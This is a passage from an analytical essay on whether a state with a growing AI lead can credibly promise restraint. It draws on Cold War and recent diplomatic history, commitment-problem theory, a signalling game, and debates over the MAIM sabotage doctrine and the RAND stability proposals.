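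After Suez, Britain decided never again to be so far apart from Washington, and nuclear talks between them resumed early in 1957. France concluded that it could not depend on the Americans. It tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. The French bomb programme had begun before Suez, so the crisis strengthened an existing policy. A leader able to cut off an ally's AI models during a quarrel could expect either reaction, and perhaps both at once.

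### When the partners objected

By the late 1960s foreign governments held more dollars than the United States had gold to redeem. On 15 August 1971 Richard Nixon stopped the exchange of dollars for gold and put a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on imports. He consulted neither the IMF nor the allies. By December the allies had agreed to new exchange rates that made American exports cheaper, and he lifted the surcharge. Within two years the main currencies were floating freely, and the IMF later rewrote its rules to permit floating rates.

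The institution did not stop Nixon from breaking the gold promise in 1971, and it then adapted to his decision. But the promise had influenced American policy for years before that. In the 1960s Washington taxed purchases of foreign securities and restricted lending abroad, partly to protect its gold. This supports Jervis's argument that institutions can affect a powerful state's choices long before the crisis in which it breaks the rules. It also shows that a partner can safely rely on this effect only until the promise becomes too expensive to keep.

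Iraq is a harder case for the theory, because the rule concerned the use of force. In November 2002 the United States obtained a Security Council resolution that gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. It then supported a second resolution, dropped it for lack of votes and invaded in March 2003 without an explicit mandate. The Council may have affected the timing and the public arguments, but it did not change the decision to invade. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey, which forced the United States to change its invasion plan. At least one ally therefore made it harder for the United States to act against its partners' wishes.

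No ally left NATO over Iraq. Two years later, Ikenberry thought that America and the world seemed "increasingly estranged". He saw a structural cause in the lack of a common enemy, which made it easier for the United States to act alone and meant its partners needed its protection less. He still expected Washington to return to rules and institutions because ruling by other means would be too burdensome.

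His best evidence may be an episode that Porter cites for the opposite purpose. In 2002 George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. He withdrew them 20 months later, when the European Union threatened tariffs of its own. The Cato Institute paper rightly treats this as another case of American protectionism. But the World Trade Organization had ruled against the American tariffs, which made it clear to everyone that the injured partners were entitled to retaliate, and they were strong enough to do so. Their retaliation would have been the penalty from the two-period example, and the threat of it was large enough to make the United States back down.

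Steel mattered to a few American states and their voters, but not to national survival or the government's main aims abroad. Where the stakes were higher, as in Iraq and over the atomic bomb, the partners could make American conduct more difficult or wait for it to change, but neither was enough to stop it. A promise about the military use of AI would belong with these higher-stakes cases.

### The offer to the Soviet Union in 1946

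American officials' most ambitious offer of restraint to a rival concerned a technology that only the United States possessed, which makes the offer the obvious precedent for an AI leader.

In March 1946 a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought that inspectors alone could not police a world in which every country ran its own nuclear industry, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. A dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would then be proof of a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

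*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the planners hoped a "balance of facilities" would make joining less dangerous for a state that feared betrayal. They tried to reduce what the Soviet Union would lose if its trust in the United States turned out to be mistaken, rather than asking it to trust the United States forever.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he made the plan tougher. The Australian foreign minister cabled the main parts of the speech home on 14 June, the day Baruch gave it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (Evatt, 1946, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Under the plan, violators would face swift and certain punishment, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council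 could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the whole control system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | American offer | Soviet counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Controls come first, and American bombs go last | A ban comes first, and states destroy all bombs within three months |
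| Dangerous plants and materials | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Supervision | The authority inspects and licenses all other nuclear work | Two committees under the Security Council exchange information and oversee compliance |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Each state's own laws, with the veto intact |

Each side asked the other to take the first large risk. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have had to destroy its nuclear weapons before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to a uranium survey while the United States kept its bombs.

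Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. American assurances, even sincere ones, could not have removed this problem. Baruch noted that the offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so a later Congress might have refused to complete it.

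Other American conduct did not help. On 1 July, less than three weeks after the speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act a month later.

### Why the talks failed

The negotiators argued most about the veto, which was probably the least important of their differences. Critics including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it anyway, even by going to war. A Soviet veto could not have prevented that, and abolishing the veto would not have made other countries more willing to fight the Soviet Union. Baruch had emphasized the issue so much in public that he had little room to concede it.

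Inspection was a more serious obstacle. The United States needed enough access to be sure that no secret bomb project existed, and Stalin's government regarded that much access as a threat in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States this assurance without seeming to endanger the Soviet state.

According to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. Soviet documents obtained since suggest that the Soviet position did shift slightly. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that it looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The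 Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes these cables, warns against reading them as a sign that either man wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose.

The few private remarks on record support the same conclusion. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was a participant with his own role to defend, but Stalin's spending on the bomb supports his account.

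Many American officials were not sincere either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Some officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army was demobilising and could not defend Western Europe without it. Others thought the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, dismissed Soviet industry as an oxcart next to the American automobile. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

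The case bears on Ikenberry's premise that a leading state binds itself because it expects its advantage to shrink. The Americans who thought most clearly about Soviet progress, such as Bush, were among those most in favour of international control, while those who expected a long monopoly, such as Groves, saw little reason to give anything up. An AI leader convinced that its lead will grow would reason more like Groves.

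On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each probably sufficient. If so, a fairer order of steps would not have saved the plan, and its failure does not prove that a fair order would fail elsewhere. The plan still shows that an offer that looks generous can leave a rival with all the early risk.

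The Baruch Plan cannot show whether an accepted offer reduces spying, because the Soviet Union never accepted it and the spying began before it was made. The three Western leaders knew about the Soviet network in Canada by the autumn of 1945, months before Baruch presented the plan. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union during the war. The effect of spying on support for such offers is easier to see. Brown recounts that the Canadian affair strengthened those in Congress who opposed any exchange of information and cast suspicion on the scientists who had been campaigning for international control.

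### The reassurance of Moscow in 1990

German unification comes closest to a case of a rival accepting Western power because it felt reassured. In early 1990 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and, as one of the victors of 1945, a legal say over Germany's future. By that autumn it had agreed to withdraw its troops and let a united Germany belong to NATO. Ikenberry credits Western institutions with reassuring Moscow and thinks that without them these decisions would have come later and on terms less favourable to the West.

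His explanation makes sense for Germany. NATO membership kept German forces under allied command, and Moscow had reasons to prefer that to a powerful, neutral Germany without such restraint. The settlement also contained explicit commitments, so Moscow did not have to rely on the institutions alone. Germany renounced nuclear weapons and limited its army, and NATO members agreed not to station foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany. Bonn also gave Moscow about 15 billion marks in aid and credit. The Soviet economy was failing, and its leaders needed the money and Western goodwill. Reassurance was probably one of several motives, and nobody has found a good way to measure how much it mattered.

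Later events have made Ikenberry's case much harder to defend. On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that if Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance would not move "one inch eastward". The final treaty in September contained no such limit for countries east of Germany. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries, including three former Soviet republics, joined in 2004.

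Historians and political scientists disagree about what Moscow had been promised. Joshua Shifrinson argued in 2016 that American officials gave repeated informal assurances against NATO expansion, and that Soviet leaders had good reason to rely on them because much Cold War diplomacy depended on unwritten understandings. He also found that the same officials were privately keeping the option of expansion open. In the historian Mary Sarotte's account, Baker did suggest such an assurance, but George H. W. Bush soon moved away from it, and Gorbachev failed to get it in writing before he gave up his bargaining position. The historian Mark Kramer called the pledge a myth in 2009, arguing that the February talks concerned East German territory and that nobody raised Polish or Hungarian membership, which seemed remote while the Warsaw Pact still existed. Gorbachev later said that the question of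 expansion had not come up, but also that expansion violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

Kramer is right that the treaty contains no such promise. Shifrinson's evidence matters more for reassurance, because a rival acts on what it believes it has been told. None of the three accounts gives a government much reason to trust American restraint. Either there was an assurance that did not last, or there was none and the institutions that had made Germany safe for Moscow did not stop Washington from extending them towards the Soviet border.

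NATO's new members wanted to join, often urgently, because they feared Russia. To them, its openness showed that the alliance was working as it should. Enlargement reassured partners but alarmed Russia, and an AI coalition that invited more countries to share its chips and defences could face the same problem.

### Withdrawals since 2018

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The European governments objected but could not protect their companies from American penalties, and most large firms left Iran.

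A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed ceiling of 3.67 per cent. In June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. For a rival, this is a more damaging precedent than Baruch's failed offer, because Iran had accepted a bargain and given up material and equipment that would take years to replace, and then faced a new American president who thought the bargain was bad. Leaving was easy because the deal's defenders in Washington had not found enough support to make it a treaty.

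In his second term, Trump extended the pattern to institutions that mainly serve partners. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from another 66 international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The same month he threatened tariffs on Denmark and other European allies that opposed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory, but dropped the threat a few days later.

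Leaving NATO would be a far larger step, and Trump has used doubt about whether he would do it to press the allies. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, they agreed to raise their defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. According to the theory, the losses from leaving should restrain the leading state. But the allies' dependence on the United States made NATO hard to give up mainly for them. They feared an American exit more than Washington did, so the threat of one put pressure on them instead.

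Both sides of the scholarly argument had prepared for something like this during Trump's first term. Porter argued in the Cato Institute paper that presidents who coerce allies, threaten to abandon them or ignore international bodies "are not departing from tradition". He said the United States had never bound itself and that nostalgia for a rule-based past concealed this. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry conceded that Trump had raised serious doubts about the American commitment, but he expected the order to outlast American dominance. He wrote that its rules draw on centuries of agreement about sovereignty as well as on American power, and that rising states such as China benefit from many of them. In his view, these states want more authority within the system and have little reason to overthrow it.

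Porter's claim is too sweeping, because the steel tariffs and the years when the United States kept its gold promise show that rules sometimes changed American behaviour. But the withdrawals fit his account better than Ikenberry's expectation in 2000 that such commitments would become harder to abandon as they aged. For example, the World Health Organization was 76 years old when Trump ordered the United States to leave.

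Ikenberry's later position is easier to defend, but it concedes a good deal. Trade rules and United Nations agencies may well survive without American leadership. But a government worried about American AI would want to know whether such institutions can hold the United States to a promise, and an order that survives after the United States abandons its leadership has not done so.

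## Why a large and growing lead makes promises hard to believe

When the United States left the Iran deal, it was about as strong relative to Iran as when it had signed, and the main change was the president. A promise of restraint in AI would also have to survive new presidents, but the United States might be far stronger by the time anyone tested the promise than when it made it. Political scientists have studied promises by rising states mainly as a cause of war.

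### The commitment problem

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than a war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states might fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and each has an incentive to misrepresent its own. They may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Or they may expect one side to break a settlement later, even though both prefer it to war, since no authority above them enforces agreements. This is called the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell traced several routes to war to this problem and found a large, rapid shift in power behind each.

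In an example with invented numbers, two states share a benefit worth 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year, which is half of the remaining 0.8. If the rival waits, the leader can expect 0.72 a year from a war and will accept no less in any bargain, so the rival can get at most 0.28.

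The leader and the rival would both prefer a permanent 55 to 45 split to a war today, from which each expects only 0.4 a year. But next year the leader would want to abandon the split. It could offer the rival more now to make up for this, but it can give at most the whole of this year's benefit. If the rival values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, taking everything this year and 0.28 a year afterwards is worth 3.52 to it in total, while fighting now is worth 4.0. The rival therefore attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything and both know the permanent split would be better.

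If both states care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − *w*) > *w*, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and *w* is the share of the benefit that a war destroys. When a war destroys a fifth of the benefit, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. When it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, which is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons.

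In this theory, nobody can trust a state whose power is rising. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state and its rival would both prefer a guarantee of good behaviour to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. In the usual historical examples, the rising state starts out behind. An AI leader would already be ahead and still rising, so other states would doubt its promises as they would any rising state's, and also fear it as they would any dominant state.

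Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI would be an exception only if automated research made the lead compound within months. The rarity of past cases is a reason to doubt this will happen, but it also means governments would have little experience to draw on if it did.

More openness would not necessarily help. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Hitler's absorption of Austria might or might not be the first step in an eastward expansion. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain went to war after becoming more certain about its opponent. A Chinese government that received honest reports on American AI might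 likewise learn that the lead was smaller than it had feared, or that it was compounding.

Powell also describes how war can start without anyone breaking a promise. A state may find that arming forever to deter an attack would cost more than fighting once to try to remove the threat. A rival that had to keep rebuilding its submarines, launchers and networks against each new generation of American AI could reach that conclusion even if the United States never threatened it. A believable promise would help because the rival could spend less on preparing for the promise to be broken.

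### Two ways for a promise to go bad

Patell and Guest apply this theory to AI. The promise they consider is narrower than any made to the partners in Ikenberry's account. The United States would promise not to trample its adversaries, but it would not have to give them a seat on a council or a share in its decisions. Even this promise faces two difficulties.

One obstacle has been called the power shift problem. A promise made now may not hold once the country that made it has become far stronger. Other states can still resist the United States today, so its current behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if they could not. Penalties would also lose force as its economy grew. A fine of a hundred billion dollars would hurt the present American government, but it might be trivial to one whose economy was many times larger. The threat of a damaged reputation deters only a state that still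 needs other states, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not.

The type shift problem concerns changes in a state's aims rather than its strength. A state that is benign today may have different leaders later, or the same leaders may come to want more. Standard signalling models assume that a state's "type", meaning how much it wants to exploit an advantage, stays the same. An adversary has no reason to assume this about a country that elects a president every four years. It may also suspect that overwhelming power would change whoever held it, and no official's record can show whether it would, because no official has ever held that much power.

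### The signalling game

To see which promises could work, Patell and Guest set up a game between a leader and a rival. A restrained leader gains nothing by trampling the rival. An aggressive leader gains an amount they call V_D, the value of dominance. The leader knows which type it is, but the rival knows only the odds. The game then has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a signal of restraint, which has a cost of *m*.
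2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If the rival has waited, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and either tramples the rival or leaves it alone. Trampling costs the rival V_B, which is more than *c*. If the leader leaves the rival alone, both score zero, apart from any part of *m* that the leader still has to pay.

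The signal's effect depends on when the leader pays *m* and whether it can avoid or recover the payment by behaving well. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost on this basis. A public pledge *ties the leader's hands* if breaking it would bring a penalty and keeping it would cost nothing. A *sunk cost* is money the leader spends at once and never gets back. An *instalment cost* falls due later, whatever the leader does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. A *reducible cost* is like a deposit that the leader pays at the start and recovers if it behaves well.

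In the table, dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and sending the signal subtracts 120 from the leader's score. The last two columns show the leader's score if the rival waits.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Tramples the rival | Leaves it alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does | −20 | −120 |
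| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible | At once, with a refund for good behaviour | −20 | 0 |

Under sunk and instalment costs, trampling still leaves the leader better off by 100, just as it would with no signal. The leader spends the money either way, so the expense gives it no reason to hold back.

Sunk costs might still reveal a leader's type if only a restrained leader would pay them. Mobilising troops sometimes shows resolve in this way, because it is expensive and a bluffing government may not think it worth the money. But an AI leader wants to look harmless, which benefits an aggressive leader more than a restrained one, so the aggressive leader has more reason to pay.

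Suppose that the rival will attack any leader that fails to pay, and that the leader loses 10 if attacked. A restrained leader will pay up to 10 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader will pay up to 110, because paying also preserves its chance at dominance, which it values at 100. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader is far more than the restrained one would pay. The same is true if the leader pays in instalments. A government that spent heavily on AI safety to show its good intentions would therefore do little to convince a suspicious rival, although the research might be worth having for other reasons.

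Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalise the leader only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that breaks its promise gains the value of dominance, V_D, minus the penalty, *m*, so it leaves the rival alone if *m* is at least V_D. If dominance is worth 100, a penalty of 99 is too small and a penalty of 100 is just enough. The earlier two-period example had the same condition with smaller numbers.

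Both types of leader make the same pledge, and neither would profit from breaking it, so the rival waits without needing to know which type it faces. Because China lacks the trust in American intentions that Schweller saw among Western states, only a promise that would bind an aggressive American government could fully reassure it.

Patell and Guest find one case in which the pledge does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may be so afraid of losing its advantage that it would rather fight at once than hold the advantage without using it. In this example, such a leader refuses to make the pledge if the penalty is at least 110. The rival learns the leader's type from the refusal, but the result is the war that everyone was trying to avoid.

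A deposit has an advantage over a pledge because the leader can lose it even if nobody is outraged. But in the game, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, on top of the cost of the war, so a government unsure whether its offer would succeed might hesitate to make it.

### How large the penalty would have to be

Nobody knows what a decisive strategic advantage would be worth, but it would be worth more than anything governments usually stake on a promise, because it would include the outcome of every future dispute with the rival. The penalty for breaking the promise would also have to grow with the lead. Suppose dominance is worth 25 to an aggressive leader when it signs, and its value doubles every year. A fixed penalty of 100 would deter a breach for two years and then fail. If economic growth also halved how much the penalty mattered to the leader each year, the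 penalty and the value of dominance would both be 50 after one year, and the promise would fail after that. Whoever set the penalty would have to guess the speed of AI progress in advance.

The alternative to a penalty is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the feared act impossible or very difficult for the leader to carry out. It removes the need to decide how large a penalty should be, because an aggressive leader that cannot carry out the act has no gain to weigh against one. The rival would still have to be sure that the guarantee was real.

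### How much risk a rival would accept

A rival may be willing to wait even if the penalty is too small to rule out a breach. In an appendix on type shifts, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability *p* before it obtains its advantage. The rival expects to lose *p* times V_B if it waits, where V_B is its loss from subjugation, and is certain to lose *c*, its loss from war, if it attacks. It therefore waits if *p* is no greater than *c* divided by V_B. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 50 from subjugation, it waits as long as *p* is no greater than 20 per cent.

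The appendix presents this as a way for restraint to break down after the leader has bound itself, but that does not follow from its game. Restraint in the game already requires the penalty *m* to be at least V_D, and a penalty that large stops an aggressive leader whether it was aggressive from the start or became so after an election. The change of type matters only if the new leader would gain more than *m*, for instance if it valued dominance at 150 and the penalty was 100.

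The 20 per cent limit is still useful if *p* is redefined slightly, as the chance that the leader's gain from trampling will exceed the penalty when it decides whether to trample. This definition covers both problems that Patell and Guest describe, since *p* rises as the lead grows, the penalty weakens, or leaders with larger ambitions take office.

The game also assumes that a decisive advantage is certain to arrive. Patell and Guest think that real adversaries would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would want to use it to subjugate them. Suppose a rival gives the first a probability of 0.4, the second 0.5 if the first is true, and the third 0.5 if both are. The chance of subjugation is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Waiting has an expected loss of 5, half the loss from a war, so the rival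 waits. The rival in the two-period example had to be 92 per cent sure of the leader's word, but it could refuse the bargain and still be fairly safe. Here the alternative to waiting is a war that the rival would rather avoid.

Much of the case for restraint rests on these doubts. But promises affect only the third number, the chance China assigns to American aggression, while technical progress raises the other two. To keep waiting, China would therefore need to trust the United States more as American systems became more frightening. If breakthroughs raised both of the other numbers to 0.8, their product would be 0.64, and China would wait only if it put the chance of aggression at about 31 per cent or less. If both rose to 1, that threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

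A rival might also expect the American advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up or to gain strength in another field. Patell and Guest point out that the promise would then only need to last until the balance changed. A guarantee that held for five years could be valuable to a government that expected to need it for four.

The limit also depends heavily on what the rival would have to do. If preventive action meant a nuclear war and a loss of 45, the rival would wait even if it thought subjugation was 90 per cent likely. If it meant a hacking operation and a loss of 1, any probability above 2 per cent would justify it. Reassurance that would easily prevent a war might therefore not prevent sabotage.

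The comparison overstates the value of sabotage, because in the game an attack ends the danger for good. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticises the standard theory of preventive war for not specifying how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. The criticism applies strongly to AI. A rival that wrecks a training run may gain a few months before the leader repairs the damage, and it gives the leader a new reason for hostility. The rival then has to attack again or accept the lead.

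### A fading lead and a growing one

In Ikenberry's account, a leading state binds itself partly because it expects to decline. A leader that expects its advantage to keep growing can put off binding itself until next year, when others will be weaker and have to accept less.

Ikenberry had to explain why weaker states would not hold out for better terms. With a growing AI lead, waiting would bring them worse terms, so they would want an agreement quickly and the leader would be the one to delay. Partners might then accept a weak promise because they expected nothing better, and a rival might decide to act while it still could.

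Powell's theory suggests a further difference between the postwar order and an AI preponderance. After 1945, Western Europe and Japan were the rising powers, so their promises were the most at risk from shifting power. They might have accepted American rules while they were poor and rejected them once they had recovered. Institutions that locked them into those rules reduced this danger. The United States had to reassure them about the power it already had, but not about a further leap in it. In an AI preponderance, the dominant state would also be the rising one, so institutions designed mainly to bind the other states would not address the more serious problem, which is that the leader might break its own promises as its power grew.

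Ikenberry's claim that a larger gap makes binding easier is compatible with this argument about growth. He is describing the size of the gap when the war ends, while the commitment problem depends on how fast the gap changes afterwards. A large but stable AI lead might fit his theory well, because the leader could make concessions and stay ahead, and it would not expect to be able to break its word later without consequences. A modest lead that is expected to grow very fast would be the worst case, because the leader has little to spare now and a strong reason to wait until it is further ahead.

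A growing lead would weaken the leverage of partners in particular. If AI helped the United States produce advanced chipmaking machines at home, a partner's threat to stop supplying them would lose its force. Partners would do better to ask for commitments that are hard to undo, and to ask while the leader still depends on them.

An AI leader would still have one strong motive for restraint, which is to avoid being attacked while it grows. Patell and Guest base their case on this motive. They answer the objection that restraint is an undue concession by saying that it is meant to benefit the United States, since even a war that America won would be extremely damaging. They note that Washington at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable when it could have sought the ability to win a nuclear war. But this motive is strongest before the leader gains its advantage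 and largely disappears afterwards. A rival would notice that a leader that fears only a preventive attack needs its institutions to last just until the danger has passed, unlike a leader that expects to decline and wants them to endure.

### Sabotage in place of trust

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any promise to solve this problem. They argue that a state close to a monopoly on advanced AI would threaten the survival of its rivals, who would disable its projects before it gained one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

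The proposed attacks would start quietly. Spies would find out what a project is doing, then insiders or hackers would tamper with its training data or the model itself so that the finished system performs poorly. If this failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on a datacentre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site or threaten other targets. Quiet sabotage is hard to detect because training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes. Burying datacentres would make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

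The argument is mainly against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Satellites could easily detect such a project, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The plan assumes that China would do nothing while the United States prepared to dominate it. States have considered preventive attacks over lesser threats. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

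In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest quote this line and object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could cultivate trust by demonstrating restraint. The objection is fair, but Patell and Guest's own game supports Hendrycks and Khoja in the hardest case, when the rival is sure that the advantage is coming and no available penalty matches its value. The two sides disagree mostly about how close the real world is to that case.

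Under the sabotage doctrine, a rival may also fear that the leader will lose control of its own AI, with consequences for everyone. No promise about intentions could remove this fear, because even a completely sincere American government could cause such an accident. China would therefore want evidence about American safety practices as well as American aims, and it could have a reason for sabotage even if it believed every assurance it received.

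### Gradual arrival and near-parity

The most developed alternative comes from Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. His February 2026 paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects both the threat of sabotage and the picture of AI progress behind it. He thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. If both sides prepared to strike anyway, each would grow more suspicious of the other and might act on a mistake.

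He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, but under MAIM each side would stand ready to strike first. His objection is strongest against bombing and weaker against the quiet tampering at the lower end of the scale, which needs neither hundreds of targets nor a declared war.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need to be tested and factories built, so a lead in models would take years to become a lead in power. Powell's analysis gives this argument some formal support, because its result depends on whether power shifts by a large amount in a single period. In the earlier numerical example, the rival attacked because the leader had only one year to compensate it. If the same shift took ten years,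 the leader would have ten years' worth of benefits to offer, and 4.0 would no longer be hard to match.

The argument depends on the forecast being right. Mazarr himself says that a single, profound threshold could change everything, and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. When he wrote, most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not see a moment of serious strategic disadvantage approaching. Amodei's later claim that AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer could change that view if Chinese officials believe it. Many small steps within a few months would also look much like a leap to a government that needs years to respond.

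Under his strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would use new capabilities in ways that did not suggest it meant to subjugate anyone. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its own society much harder to damage. He puts most weight on this resilience, which includes dispersing datacentres, protecting infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

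Mazarr's plan relies less on American goodwill because a broken promise would do less harm. In the game, a country that can absorb an attack and strike back has a lower V_B. If resilience cut China's loss from American aggression from 50 to 20, and its loss from war stayed at 10, China could wait while the risk of aggression was up to 50 per cent. The United States would therefore have an interest in China's defences as well as its own, though few people in Washington would find that easy to accept.

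But the plan does not show how a rival could come to accept American dominance. Mazarr wants "AI equivalence" and speaks of staying even, although he also says the United States must not surrender a significant lead to others. Hendrycks and his colleagues likewise reject a bid for monopoly. The two proposals disagree about almost everything else, but both try to keep any one state from becoming dominant. Patell and Guest instead ask whether a dominant state could make itself tolerable, and they claim only that the idea is plausible enough to compare with the alternatives.

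An American government that followed Mazarr would have to give up Amodei's aim of keeping the lead "as large as possible". This would reassure China more than any pledge America made while its lead kept growing. Partners would have mixed feelings, because Chinese models of similar quality would give them an alternative to American ones, and so more influence in Washington, but they would lose some of the military superiority that protects them from China.

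## Whether democratic government makes the promise more believable

If other states became too weak to punish an AI leader for breaking its promise, the leader's own citizens might still do so. Ikenberry's theory also relies on those citizens while the leader's institutions are new.

Democratic government is supposed to make promises easier to check, because officials argue in public, legislators hold hearings and journalists publish leaks. It is also supposed to make them harder to break, because voters can remove a leader, Congress can refuse funding and a court can stop an unlawful order. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political harm leaders suffer at home when they go back on their word.

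American history gives some support to the idea that democratic government makes a promise of restraint more believable. In 1973 Congress cut off money for bombing in Indochina, and American planes stopped bombing Cambodia on 15 August. But the United States had bombed Cambodia secretly for fourteen months in 1969 and 1970 while the air force falsified its records, and most members of Congress learned the details only in 1973. The checks worked slowly, and only on what Congress knew about. An attack with AI might take hours and have far fewer witnesses than a bombing campaign.

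### What makes people believe a foreign promise

Nobody can test how Chinese leaders would react to a promise from an American president with overwhelming AI. The closest experiments measure how far ordinary Americans would believe promises made by others. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and promised peaceful relations in return. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more.

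Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces even if it got the islands. On a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more confidence in China's assurance, a record of restraint raised the average from 1.72 to 2.06. Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.2. People who read about the record of restraint were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand.

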